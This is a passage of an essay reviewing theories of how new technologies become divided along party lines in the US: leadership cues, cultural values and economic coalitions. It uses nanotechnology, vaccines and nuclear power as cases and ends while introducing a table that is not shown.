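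*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (2026) reports two large experiments in which giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. This suggests that people rely on their party more because they lack other information than because they are lazy. Cues should therefore be especially powerful for a new technology, which most people know little about. But learning more may not undo the effect. The party gap on climate change has grown over decades even as information has accumulated, perhaps because much of that information came with a party label.

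The political scientist Alexander Coppock raises a different difficulty. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, he argues from many survey experiments that new information tends to move people on opposite sides of an issue in the same direction by similar amounts. If a good argument raises support for a technology from 60% to 65% among Democrats, it should raise Republican support from, say, 40% to about 45%, leaving the gap at 20 points. On this evidence, people do not reject every argument that is unwelcome to their side.

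Parallel persuasion is compatible with Zaller's actual model, in which people resist a message only if they can see that it comes from the wrong side, but hard to reconcile with a crude version in which loyalty blocks any uncomfortable message. When Druckman and colleagues told participants nothing about the parties, supporters of both moved towards the stronger argument, as Coppock would expect. By contrast, Coppock (2025), in *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, reanalysed another team's experiments and confirmed that a party's endorsement raises support among its own supporters and lowers it among the other party's. Arguments can therefore change the overall level of support for a technology, while party cues change the distance between the parties.

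Coppock also warns against treating the effect of a cue as the effect of partisan loyalty. A cue can be useful information. A trade unionist who learns that pro-business politicians support a workplace technology may reasonably suspect that it will eliminate jobs, and oppose it for that reason rather than out of blind loyalty.

### Whether leaders are following voters

The most damaging objection to the leadership view is that politicians want to be re-elected, so they may choose the side they expect their supporters to want. In that case, supporters would have divided even without a cue from their party. Zaller now accepts that politicians follow expected opinion more often than his 1992 book allowed. His example is President Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would remove him if South Vietnam fell to communism. Polls at the time did not show that voters were so committed, but Kennedy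 acted as though they were. Zaller calls such opinion latent, meaning that polls may miss it but it is likely to become important later.

Latent opinion complicates any test based on who divided first. Politicians could divide over a technology years before their supporters do and still be following them, if they guessed correctly how supporters would react. Lenz's interviews rule out one kind of following, in which voters reward candidates for policies they already like, but do not show why a candidate chose the policy.

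Zaller has also changed his mind about where leaders get their ideas. His 1992 book included a parable about an imaginary country, Purple Land, in which politicians took their policies from experts who shared their outlook. He now gives more weight to interest groups and activists, whom he and his colleagues call "policy demanders". These groups help choose a party's candidates and expect commitments in return. Party leaders still shape opinion when they present the resulting package of policies to voters, who accept most of it for the sake of the few policies they care about.

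The leadership view can still be proved wrong. It predicts that the gap between the parties will be small while their leaders agree, or while each party's leaders disagree among themselves, however much attention the technology gets. Like the attention view, it also predicts that politicians will divide before their supporters do, and that the gap will usually appear first among people who follow politics. Polls and party platforms on nuclear power go back far enough to check this order, and politicians' current statements on AI provide a starting point for checking it there.

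## The view that identity and values decide

Zaller now accepts that politicians often guess correctly how their supporters will react to a new issue. The third explanation is that these reactions are predictable because they come from people's values and group loyalties. A technology can suit one group's way of life and offend another's before any party leader has mentioned it. If the two groups already lean towards different parties, the parties' supporters will divide over it, and leaders who take sides are mostly following their voters.

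### Cultural cognition

The best-known version of this view comes from Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School. He and his colleagues study cultural cognition, the tendency of people to judge risks in ways that fit their group's values. In *Fixing the Communications Failures*, Kahan (2010) writes that the values that matter most concern equality and authority, and individualism and community.

Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, measure these values with two scales. Twelve survey questions place people between hierarchy (a preference for clear ranks and authority) and egalitarianism. Eighteen more place them between individualism (the belief that people should look after themselves and be left alone) and communitarianism (putting the community's needs first). The two scales sort people into four types, such as hierarchical individualists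 and egalitarian communitarians.

According to the theory, individualists tend to dismiss the hazards of industry because taking them seriously would justify restricting markets. Hierarchs tend to dismiss them too, because complaints about hazards are also complaints about the people in charge. Egalitarians blame industry for inequality and communitarians associate it with selfishness, so both readily believe that its products are dangerous.

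Kahan gives two reasons to expect people's beliefs about facts to follow their values. People are uncomfortable thinking that behaviour they admire does harm, or that behaviour they despise does good. They also want to keep their friends. Suppose the right climate policy is worth $10,000 to someone over a lifetime, and that person's opinion has a one in ten million chance of changing the policy. Being right is then worth a tenth of a cent. Holding an opinion that friends, workmates or fellow churchgoers find contemptible could do that person far more harm. It therefore makes sense for each person to fit in, although everyone suffers if the whole country gets climate policy wrong.

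This reasoning should apply less to a technology whose dangers fall on the person who chooses to use it, such as a medicine. It also does not require people to care much about politics. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, Kahan doubts that many people define themselves by ideological groups, and he treats political outlook as a rough indicator of the groups to which people have real ties.

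### An experiment on nanotechnology

Kahan's team used nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, to study how people form opinions about something almost new to them. Polls showed that the few Americans who knew about it mostly liked it, and some commentators expected everyone else to come to like it as they learned more. The team tested that expectation in an experiment, published as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

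In December 2006 the researchers surveyed 1,862 adults from a national online panel. About 1,500 read only a short, neutral definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on possible benefits, including better medical treatments and cheaper energy, and one on possible risks, including harm from breathing in the materials and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then said whether the benefits would outweigh the risks. The table uses a scale from 1 to 4, where higher numbers favour nanotechnology.

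| Group | Definition only | Balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 |

More than 80% of those who read only the definition had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology before. The average opinion was almost the same with the extra information (2.65) as without it (2.66), because people with different values responded in opposite directions. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians did not differ significantly without the information, but with it they were 0.24 points apart. The gap between Republicans and Democrats grew from zero to 0.12, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Balanced information therefore divided people by values more clearly than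 by party.

The experiment also explains why the people who knew most about nanotechnology liked it. They were also less worried than others about mad cow disease and private gun ownership, and learning about nanotechnology cannot have caused that. Individualists were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology, so their values probably explain both their knowledge and their enthusiasm.

The two most opposed types moved apart by only about a tenth of the scale, and the team used a lenient statistical test on a fairly small informed group. The result is good evidence that values affect first impressions of a technology, but the shift is much smaller than the party gap on climate change.

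### Two vaccines

A difference in first impressions is not enough to cause a dispute over a real product. *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) shows this by comparing the vaccines against hepatitis B and the human papillomavirus (HPV). Both viruses spread through sex and can cause cancer, hepatitis B in the liver and HPV in the cervix. In the 1990s the Centers for Disease Control, the federal public health agency, recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all children. State health officials added the vaccine to the list that schools require, without a political fight.

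In 2006 the same agency recommended Gardasil, an HPV vaccine made by the drug company Merck, for girls aged 11 and 12. Dozens of states considered requiring it for school, and all but one rejected the idea over the next few years. During that debate, about 90% of children were getting the hepatitis B vaccine. By 2013 only 33% of adolescent girls had completed the HPV course, according to *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (Kahan, 2013).

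Kahan and Landrum blame the way Merck introduced the vaccine. The company sought fast-track approval, which was available only for preventing cervical cancer, so the vaccine was limited to girls at first. Newspapers and magazines then ran stories about promiscuity. Merck also paid for a campaign for school mandates in state legislatures, led by Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. Groups on the religious right had publicly promised not to oppose approval as long as the vaccine wasn't compulsory. Kahan thinks Merck was hurrying to win the market before a rival vaccine arrived. He argues that with a slower approval, regulators would have cleared the vaccine for both sexes about three years later, and parents would have first heard about it from their children's doctors.

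The events in Texas fit poorly with the view that voters simply follow their leaders. Governor Rick Perry, a Republican whom the religious right admired, ordered that girls be vaccinated before they could enrol in school. The state legislature overturned the order before anyone was vaccinated under it. Perry's support for the vaccine did not win over religious conservatives, although reporters had revealed before the vote that Merck had given money to his campaign.

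A comparison of two products cannot show which difference mattered. The HPV vaccine was for girls only, it received more publicity, and its maker lobbied for it. The attention view and the economic view can each explain the case. Uptake may also have been low partly because there was no school requirement, whatever parents thought of the vaccine.

An experiment by Kahan's team gives the identity view better support, because it left out parties, publicity and money. Participants read arguments about the HPV vaccine from invented public health experts whose values they could guess. Participants with different values moved further apart when an expert who seemed to share their values argued for the side they already favoured and an expert with opposite values argued for the other. The division disappeared when the experts swapped sides. Participants had no fixed objection to the vaccine, and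 in working out which experts to trust, they chose those who seemed to share their values.

### Party as a bundle of identities

Kahan's cultural groups are not political parties, so a clash of values divides the parties only if people with different values belong to different parties. In the middle of the twentieth century, they often belonged to the same one. The political scientist Matthew Levendusky describes how this changed in *The Partisan Sort* (2009). Much as happened on race, party leaders moved apart first, and liberals and conservatives then ended up in separate parties.

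Lilliana Mason extends the argument to social groups in *Uncivil Agreement* (2018). Republicans have become more uniformly white, Christian and conservative, while Democrats have become more uniformly liberal and include most non-white and non-religious voters. A person's party therefore reveals a good deal about their race, religion and way of life, and an attack on one of these identities, party included, feels like an attack on all of them.

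The bundle can turn an old disagreement about values into a party gap even if nobody changes their mind about the technology. Suppose 60% of churchgoers and 20% of everyone else oppose a new fertility treatment. If half of each party goes to church, 40% of each party is opposed and there is no gap. If 80% of one party and 20% of the other go to church, opposition is 52% in the first and 28% in the second. The general rule for two groups is:

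party gap = difference in opinion between the groups × difference in the groups' share of each party

Here that is 40 × 0.6, or 24 points. A technology that would have cut across the parties in 1960 could therefore divide them today. Party leaders still have a role in this explanation, since Levendusky thinks they started the sorting. But once the bundle exists, the parties can divide over a technology even if their leaders say nothing about it.

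If people hold opinions in order to fit in with their party, hearing a fellow supporter disagree should weaken those opinions. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* partly tests this in a 2026 experiment. Each of 1,983 Democrats and Republicans chose a political issue that mattered to them and discussed it briefly with an AI chatbot, which posed as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. People who met disagreement from their own side did not change their position, but they felt further from their party on the issue. They still felt this way at least a month later, when nearly all the experiment's other effects had faded. This is mild evidence against the idea that people hold their opinions only to fit in. But disagreeing with a chatbot doesn't put friendships at risk, and the participants already had views on the issues they picked.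 Opinions about an unfamiliar technology might be easier to shift.

### Whether people reason to protect their group

Scientific knowledge seems to widen existing political divisions. If people used what they know to find the truth, well-informed liberals and conservatives should agree more than badly informed ones. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, tested this on six subjects in the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. Liberals and conservatives disagreed about stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, and on each of these the disagreement was wider among people with more scientific knowledge or education on at least some of the measures. The climate result came from only 141 people. On nanotechnology and genetically modified food there was little political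 disagreement, even among people with more knowledge.

Kahan's explanation is that people who reason well are better at defending their group's position. Psychologists call reasoning towards a desired conclusion "motivated reasoning". His team tested this explanation with data that are easy to misread. Suppose 200 of 300 patients who use a skin cream get better, as do 100 of 120 who do not use it. More cream users recover, but at a lower rate, 67% against 83%. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, people who were good with numbers handled a problem of this kind much better than others when it was about a skin treatment. When the same data were presented as being about a gun ban, answers split along political lines, and the split was widest among people who were best with numbers.

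Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists four studies that did not find such effects. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), which used a large probability sample of Americans, did not find them either.

The wider pattern in Drummond and Fischhoff's data has other possible causes. They point out that gaps are wider even among people who merely think they know a lot, which suggests overconfidence. Zaller's theory predicts the same pattern because well-informed people are more likely to know where their party's leaders stand.

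Many experiments on motivated reasoning also have a design problem, as Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) explain in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. Researchers typically describe the same study as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion and see whether people judge it differently. But changing the conclusion changes both how welcome it is and how plausible the study looks to someone who already has beliefs about the subject.

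A small calculation shows how this can happen without any loyalty to a group. Ann is 90% sure that a chemical is harmful, and Bob is 10% sure. Both read a study that finds harm. Both think there is a 50% chance that the study is sound, in which case it reports the truth, and a 50% chance that it is worthless, in which case its finding is a coin toss. By the ordinary rules of probability:

Ann's chance that the study is sound = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5) = 64%

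Bob's chance that the study is sound = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 17%

Ann and Bob have both reasoned correctly from their starting beliefs, although Bob looks biased because he dismisses a study that Ann trusts. Their beliefs have also moved in the same direction, much like the parallel movement that Coppock finds in survey experiments. Ann is now 96% sure that the chemical is harmful, and Bob is 25% sure.

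Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, separated the effects of party and prior belief. Some participants judged arguments about climate change under a 28-second limit while memorising a pattern of dots, which left them little capacity to think. Others had no such constraints. Republicans who doubted human-caused warming agreed more with sceptical arguments when they had time to think, while Republicans who accepted it agreed less. If people reasoned to protect their party, both groups should have agreed more. Careful thought instead brought people's judgements closer to their existing beliefs, whichever party they supported.

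Identity is still part of the explanation. Party affected how people judged the arguments, though thinking harder did not strengthen the effect. The experiment also did not show where people's prior beliefs came from, and Bago and colleagues accept that party loyalty may have shaped them earlier, for example through people's choice of news. Their result is evidence against the idea that clever people use their intelligence to defend their side, but people may still absorb beliefs from their group without much thought.

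If people protect their group's position, more information about a new technology will keep dividing them. If they instead start from different beliefs, good evidence should slowly bring them together, provided they trust the source. The nanotechnology experiment fits both accounts, because egalitarians may already have believed that companies hide the dangers of their products.

### Predicting which technologies will divide people

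Kahan claimed in 2013 that this research could predict disputes over risk and help avoid them. The HPV case gives the claim some support. Public health experts warned in 2006 and 2007 that Merck's campaign could turn the vaccine into a political fight, and Kahan's team ran its early experiments while there was still time to change course. Kahan and Landrum wrote in 2017 that there would probably be another such dispute unless public health institutions changed, and COVID-19 vaccines did later divide the parties.

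The forecast for nanotechnology has done less well. In *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology*, the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' press release about the team's study, one researcher said it was fair to anticipate that once nanotechnology became more prominent, opinion might divide as it had over nuclear power or climate change. Another said such a split was not inevitable. Drummond and Fischhoff's data, which run to 2010, show no link between political conservatism and views of nanotechnology, though religious fundamentalists were warier of it. Supporters of the theory can fairly reply that nanotechnology never became prominent enough to test the forecast.

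Genetically modified food is harder to explain on this view. Large companies sell it and environmental groups have campaigned against it for decades, so it should be among the technologies most likely to set egalitarians against individualists. Yet Drummond and Fischhoff found no significant link between political conservatism and views on it, and Kahan's own data on food match this result.

Even the direction of a split is difficult to predict. People with traditional views of sex roles and a strong belief in individual choice were the ones who thought the HPV vaccine's risks outweighed its benefits, although they might have been expected to dismiss the risks of an industrial product. They saw a question about teenage sex and parents' rights, not one about industry. To predict their reaction, a researcher would have had to know in advance how they would see the vaccine. Kahan and Landrum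 say that no risk is bound to divide people and that the outcome depends on how the public first meets it. They may well be right, but then a technology's features are not enough to forecast its politics.

Researchers can use the theory to make predictions if they record, before any dispute, who is promoting a technology and how people are likely to hear about it. The theory predicts that people with different values will come to disagree about a technology if its first prominent champions all belong to one cultural group and the public hears about it through a legislative fight. It predicts no such divide if people hear about the technology from doctors or other professionals whom all groups trust.

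The order of events also helps distinguish this view from the leadership view. If identity and values decide, people with different values should disagree before party leaders take sides, and the parties' supporters should differ even among people who cannot say where the parties stand. If those people show no gap until they learn their party's position, their leaders are the more likely cause.

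## The view that economic interests decide

Party leaders need money, volunteers and endorsements to win elections, and many of the organisations that supply these want to protect their incomes. On the fourth view, each party takes the side of the companies, unions, regions and donors in its coalition, and its supporters then adopt that position. A technology divides the parties if it makes one coalition richer at the expense of the other.

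### Parties as coalitions of organised groups

*A Theory of Political Parties* (2012), by Kathleen Bawn, John Zaller and four other political scientists, gives this view its strongest form. It describes a party as a coalition of interest groups and activists who want to use government for their own goals, with politicians as their agents. An older tradition treats a party as a team of politicians who want office and adopt whatever policies will win it. McCarty and Schickler's *On the Theory of Parties* (2018) explains how the coalition theory works before criticising it.

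No single group can deliver a majority of votes, so several groups agree to support each other's demands over many elections. They control politicians mainly through nominations. A candidate who rejects an important group's demand risks losing its money and endorsement to a rival who accepts it, so most nominees already agree with the coalition.

Voters do little to stop this because they have what the theory calls a blind spot, a range of policies they cannot tell apart. Suppose the average voter wants a 10% tax on the makers of a new technology but would not notice the difference between 5% and 15%. The party that the makers support can offer 5%, the party that their opponents support can offer 15%, and neither loses votes. Few people know anything about how to regulate a new technology, so the blind spot should be wide at first and shrink as the public learns more. Wayne Steger, a political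 scientist who has revised the theory, adds that competition between the parties limits how much a coalition can get away with.

The public splits last, by following party cues as in the leadership view, but in the economic view the leaders' positions come from the groups that chose them.

Environmental policy is the best example. David Karol, in *Red, Green, and Blue*, writes that business has leaned Republican since Abraham Lincoln's time, when the party's tariffs brought manufacturers into its coalition. Unions became the core of the Democratic Party in the 1930s. When the modern environmental movement developed in the 1960s and 1970s, most of its opponents were businesses, especially fossil fuel producers. Democratic politicians could therefore adopt its demands more easily than Republicans could, despite some conflict between environmentalists and unions. Karol argues that the environment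 was likely to divide the parties, with the Democrats friendlier to the movement, but he does not think the coalitions explain each party's exact policies.

### How parties change sides

Party positions can change when coalitions or their demands change. In *Party Position Change in American Politics*, Karol (2009) describes three ways this happens. In coalition maintenance, politicians adjust their position to keep the support of a group already in their coalition. In group incorporation, they take a new position to win a group over. In coalition expansion, they try to please the wider public on an issue that no organised group cares much about.

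Trade is his example of coalition maintenance. American unions supported President Kennedy's bill for freer trade in 1962, but by the early 1970s imports were threatening their members' jobs and they were demanding import quotas. Democrats, once the party of low tariffs, became the more protectionist party. In 1993 President Clinton championed the North American Free Trade Agreement, but unions opposed it, and most House Democrats sided with the unions, voting against it by 156 to 102.

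His chapter *Coalition Group Incorporation* uses abortion and gun control as examples. Incorporation is usually slower than maintenance, because some long-serving politicians never accept the newcomers, and the party changes fully only when others replace those politicians. A technology that threatens an existing member of a coalition should therefore divide the parties sooner than one that creates a new industry with no party ties.

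### Who gains and who pays

The political scientist James Q. Wilson devised a scheme for predicting which groups will fight over a policy. It sorts policies by whether their costs and benefits fall heavily on a few people or lightly on many. He set it out in the 1980 book *The Politics of Regulation*. According to Contemporary Thinkers' summary of the book, he had sent students into government agencies to test the theory, which he thought misguided, that regulators serve the industries they regulate.

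This matters because people with a lot at stake have more reason to organise. Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar, traces the point to the economist Mancur Olson and adds that ordinary voters have little incentive even to learn about most policy proposals. Consider a new technology with these yearly effects:

| Group | Size | Effect on each member | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | 10 companies | Gains $200 million | Gain of $2 billion |
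| Displaced workers | 20,000 people | Loses $50,000 | Loss of $1 billion |
| Users | 100 million people | Gains $30 | Gain of $3 billion |

Users gain the most in total, but few people would give up an afternoon to defend $30 a year. A company with $200 million at stake will hire lobbyists. A worker who stands to lose $50,000 also has good reason to act, but 20,000 workers find it much harder to organise than ten companies do, unless they already have a union.

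Wilson's scheme classifies policies, so a single technology can produce all four of his types of politics, depending on the policy proposed.

| Proposal | Who gains | Who pays | Wilson's name for the politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax the producers to compensate displaced workers | A few | A few | Interest-group politics |
| Subsidise the producers out of general taxation | A few | Many | Client politics |
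| Make the producers cut prices for all users | Many | A few | Entrepreneurial politics |
| Teach every adult to use the technology, out of general taxation | Many | Many | Majoritarian politics |

A teaching slide from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB 2001) gives rivers and harbours projects as an example of client politics and closing loopholes as an example of entrepreneurial politics.

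### When the result is a party fight

Wilson's table shows which groups will oppose each other, but the parties divide only if those groups belong to different coalitions. With the tax to compensate displaced workers, if the producers fund Republicans and the workers' union supports Democrats, the two parties will take opposite sides and their supporters will hear opposing cues. If both groups belong to the Democratic coalition, the dispute will be inside the Democratic Party, and Republicans can side with whichever group they hope to attract.

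A third possibility is that both parties contain producers and displaced workers, perhaps because the industry and the jobs are spread across many states, so the issue cuts across the parties. Karol gives Prohibition, the ban on alcohol, as an example of an issue that did this for a long time. Republicans supported it somewhat more on average, but both parties had many supporters and opponents of it until the national debate ended in 1933. If the workers have no union, there may be little conflict, because only the producers are lobbying and politicians in both parties have reason to please them.

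A subsidy for the producers is also unlikely to divide the parties, because the taxpayers who fund it each lose too little to organise. McCarty and Schickler note that in classic studies of lobbying, the most successful groups were well established in both parties. Farm and food companies have often had allies in both. An industry that wants favours whichever party governs has good reason to keep its technology out of party politics.

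It is harder to predict whether the parties will divide over price controls. The users who would benefit are not organised, so a politician or campaign group has to act for them. The parties will divide if that campaign group belongs to the coalition opposed to the producers. Environmental groups were once small. The Sierra Club grew from 10,000 members in 1956 to 200,000 by 1981, and the environmental movement's growing role in elections gave politicians a reason to seek its support.

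Organised groups have little at stake in the education programme, so the economic view makes no prediction about it. Politicians are free to experiment, and any party gap would have to come from something other than those groups' interests, such as general attitudes to public spending.

Economic interests can also divide the parties over the money from a technology without dividing them over the technology itself. Offshore oil was a major issue in the 1952 presidential election, but the parties disagreed about who should get the revenue from oil leases, not about whether to drill. Most Democrats wanted the revenue to go to the federal government, while Republicans and the oil companies wanted it to go to the states.

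### Energy jobs and votes in Congress

Votes in Congress on the environment divided more along party lines as the coalitions changed. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (Karol 2018) uses the ratings from 0 to 100 that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group, gives to members of Congress. In 1969–70 most members had mixed records, and Democrats scored only modestly higher than Republicans on average. By 2015–16 most members scored near 0 or near 100, depending largely on their party.

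Over the same period, jobs in energy, mining and farming moved from Democratic to Republican constituencies.

| Share of jobs in members' constituencies | Party | 1971–72 | 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and mining | Democrats | 0.40% | 0.24% |
| | Republicans | 0.27% | 0.74% |
| Farming | Democrats | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| | Republicans | 1.8% | 1.5% |

Local industry cannot be the main cause of this split, even though politicians seem to be defending it. Karol compared senators who represented the same state for different parties, and so had the same mines, farms and voters. If local jobs explained the split, the two senators should have voted alike, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans in these states was about as wide as in the whole Senate, and in a few Congresses wider.

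The theory of parties as national coalitions is consistent with the result of this test, because a Republican senator from any state depends on a party in which fossil fuel companies are influential. But the test does not favour this theory over its rivals, because senators from the same state would also vote differently if they were following their national leaders or if their own supporters had different values.

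Energy policy also did not cause most of the change in the table. Much of the oil industry was in Texas, Louisiana and Oklahoma, which were historically Democratic, and white southerners moved to the Republicans mainly for reasons other than energy policy. A region's economic interests can become associated with a different party because its voters switched for unrelated reasons.

### Whether people vote with their wallets

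The main objection to the economic view is that people's own economic interests are a poor guide to their political opinions. Sears, Lau and colleagues (1980), in *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting*, tested this on unemployment, national health insurance, law and order, and the busing of children to integrate schools. Having a personal stake in an issue had very little effect on people's opinions about it or how they voted on it. Long-standing loyalties and outlooks, such as party and ideology, mattered much more, and data covering the next three decades gave the same result. David Sears and Carolyn Funk later reviewed many such studies and also found that self-interest usually had weak effects, except when the stakes were large and obvious, as with a property tax cut for homeowners.

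Whether self-interest has only a weak effect on political opinions is disputed. ProSocial World's *We like to think people vote against their self interest* reports that over half of unemployed people want more spending on unemployment benefits, compared with about a quarter of full-time workers. Roughly three quarters of the unemployed, but less than half of full-time workers, think the government should ensure them a decent standard of living. These differences are large, but they concern a benefit that people either receive or do not, and a new technology's effect on someone's income is usually less clear.

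Even strong self-interest could not produce a wide party gap directly, because most people have too little at stake. Suppose a technology displaces 1% of all adults, more than a hundred times as many as in the example above. Suppose also that all of them oppose it, compared with 30% of everyone else, and that all of them are Democrats. If Democrats are half the population, displaced workers make up 2% of the party. The rule for two groups gives:

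party gap = 70 points × 0.02 = 1.4 points

Defenders of the economic view reply that interests work through organisations. A union with 20,000 members can threaten to withhold money and volunteers from a candidate, whose position then spreads to millions of supporters with nothing at stake. If so, polls should find wide gaps between the parties even though people's own economic interests have little effect on their opinions. This is roughly what polls on climate change find.

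The reply makes the theory consistent with the polls, but it requires evidence that groups control politicians. McCarty and Schickler find that evidence too weak. The theory predicts that party insiders will settle on a presidential nominee before the primaries and that voters will ratify the choice, yet it failed to predict the nominations of Barack Obama and Donald Trump. Endorsements are also ambiguous evidence, because endorsers sometimes follow voters. In 2016 many Republican politicians held back from endorsing Jeb Bush or Marco Rubio because the two were doing badly in the polls.

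Protect Democracy's *How Did We Get Here* describes a more modest alternative, in which ambitious politicians run the party but must attend to the groups whose support they need. Karol is closer to this view than Bawn's article is, although he co-wrote the article. This view is easier to defend, and it is enough to support the claim that economic interests help decide which technologies divide the parties.

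The theory also does not predict which groups will become allies. Imagine three equal groups, A, B and C, any two of which can win an election and divide $90 of benefits. A and B agree to take $45 each. C then offers B $60 and keeps $30. A, left with nothing, offers C $45, and the bidding can continue forever. Real coalitions are much more stable, partly because groups lose something by breaking old ties, which a new industry does not have. The theory can predict what a party will do about a technology that threatens one of its existing groups, but it is much less useful for predicting which party the makers of a wholly new technology will join.

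### Which came first

The economic view and the leadership view both predict that politicians will divide over a technology before their supporters do. To tell the two views apart, researchers have to look at what happened before the politicians divided. If companies and unions had already allied with the parties and were asking for a particular policy, that supports the economic view. If leaders took sides first and companies then moved their donations to the friendlier party, that supports the leadership view. Donations, endorsements and lobbying records are dated, so researchers can check the timing for technology donors too.

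Business and unions had chosen their parties decades before environmentalism became a political cause, which supports the economic view of how the parties divided on the environment. But those alliances also came before almost every other modern dispute, including the many that did not divide the parties. The date when a group made its demand about the technology in question is more informative.

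Group incorporation complicates this test, because a politician may take a position to attract an industry that has not yet chosen a party. The politician then moves first even though the industry's money is the motive, so researchers need to check whether the industry was already organised and asking for that policy. The evidence is clearer when a group and a party leader want different things, as on the North American trade agreement, or when a group changes its mind. If a party follows its unions or companies when their interests change, while its leaders' stated principles stay the same, the leaders were probably not the original cause of the party's position. The economic view is wrong about a technology if the parties divide over it even though the groups with the most at stake gave equally to both parties and asked both for the same thing.

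## Nuclear power: whether leaders or voters divided first

Both parties backed nuclear power when it entered American politics more than seventy years ago. Republicans now favor it more than Democrats do, usually by 10 to 30 points, a much smaller gap than on climate change. Reactors split uranium atoms to heat water, and the steam drives a generator. This technology has hardly changed since the first commercial reactors opened in the late 1950s, so something else must explain why the parties came to see it differently.

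### Two decades of agreement

The Republican president Dwight Eisenhower promoted civilian nuclear power in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, and the following year Congress allowed private companies to own reactors. In 1957 he signed a law, sponsored by the Democrats Melvin Price and Clinton Anderson, that capped what the industry would have to pay after an accident. Hardly anyone in either party wanted to do without nuclear power, but the parties argued over who should build and own the reactors, much as they had argued over the ownership of offshore oil in 1952. In 1956 the Democrats Albert Gore senior and Chet Holifield proposed that the government build some reactors itself, and their bill passed the Senate but failed in the House.

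Most voters were in favour too. *Nuclear Cognition* (De Kirby and Nordhaus, 2022) reviews fifty years of research and puts public support at 70–80% until about 1977. It was written for the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that wants more nuclear power, and ends with advice on how to win people over, but its history of the polls is still the most complete account of how opinion changed.

### Activists, ballot measures and party platforms

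The first opponents were scientists and activists. In the 1960s and early 1970s, anti-nuclear campaigners looked for experts who disagreed with the official view of reactor safety, and many of those they found were biologists. One was Barry Commoner, who combined warnings about radiation with attacks on the electric utilities and oil companies. In 1974 the Sierra Club, one of the largest environmental groups, came out against building new reactors.

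De Kirby and Nordhaus take the order of events from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. Experts dissented in public, press coverage grew and became more hostile, Congress and the courts took up the subject, and public support fell last. This order is good evidence that ordinary voters did not start the dispute. But Baumgartner and Jones explain the fall in overall support, which could have happened without a gap between the parties. The people who acted first were not party leaders either. They look more like the "policy demanders" of the coalition theory, who had yet to find a party to work through.

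In 1976, California's politicians were prepared to restrict nuclear power when most of the state's voters were not. In June, opponents of nuclear power put a measure on the ballot that would have severely restricted plants, and Californians rejected it by about two to one. Registered Democrats outnumbered Republicans in the state, so many Democrats must have voted no. Shortly before the vote, the Democratic-controlled legislature had passed a milder law that stopped new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Voters in Arizona, Colorado, Montana, Ohio, Oregon and Washington rejected measures similar to California's in November.

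The national party platforms also differed in 1976. Democrats wanted to keep dependence on nuclear power to the minimum necessary, while Republicans called for its accelerated use. Four years later, Democrats promised to retire nuclear plants in an orderly way as other fuels became available, and Republicans again called for acceleration. The platforms therefore began to diverge before public support collapsed, as the leadership view predicts. But activists had already been making their demands for several years, so the economic view's emphasis on organised groups fits equally well.

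Voters were already divided over nuclear power in the mid-1970s, but by sex. De Kirby and Nordhaus report that 65% of men and 46% of women supported it, a 19-point difference that no party leader had encouraged. The identity view predicts this kind of divide, and it has lasted. In 2025, Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* put the difference between men and women at 30 points. This difference contributes little to the party gap, though, because both parties contain many men and many women. If women were 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans, the rule for two groups would give a party gap of 30 × 0.1, or 3 points.

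### Carter and the Clinch River reactor

Members of Congress took much longer to divide along party lines than the platforms did. The best record of this is a series of votes on the Clinch River reactor in Tennessee, planned as the country's first large breeder. A breeder reactor makes more fuel than it uses, in the form of plutonium, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both technologies worried governments because plutonium can also be used in bombs.

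President Ford, a Republican, put commercial reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel on hold in October 1976. Carter, a Democrat, deferred it indefinitely in April 1977 and asked Congress to end the Clinch River breeder reactor project. GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979) lists his reasons as the spread of nuclear weapons, a reduced need for breeders, and the project's cost, small size and outdated design. None of these is an objection to ordinary reactors. After the Three Mile Island accident, Carter said that the country could not give up nuclear power.

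In September 1977 the House voted 246 to 162 against ending the Clinch River breeder reactor project (League of Conservation Voters, *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor I*, 1977). Republicans held about 146 seats, so at least 100 Democrats must have voted against their own president. Even if every Republican voted to keep the reactor, at least 38% of voting Democrats did too, so the gap between the parties was at most 62 points.

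The Harvard Crimson's *Breeder Politics* describes normally liberal senators arguing for nuclear interests in their home states. One of them, the Idaho Democrat Frank Church, called Carter's policy "a formula for nuclear isolation". Politicians of both parties tended to support nuclear research when jobs in their state depended on it.

The table uses the League's scorecards for the House votes of 1975, 1977, 1978, 1979, 1981 and 1982 and the Senate votes of 1981, 1982 and 1983. Some of the proposals would have ended the project, and others would only have reduced its funding.

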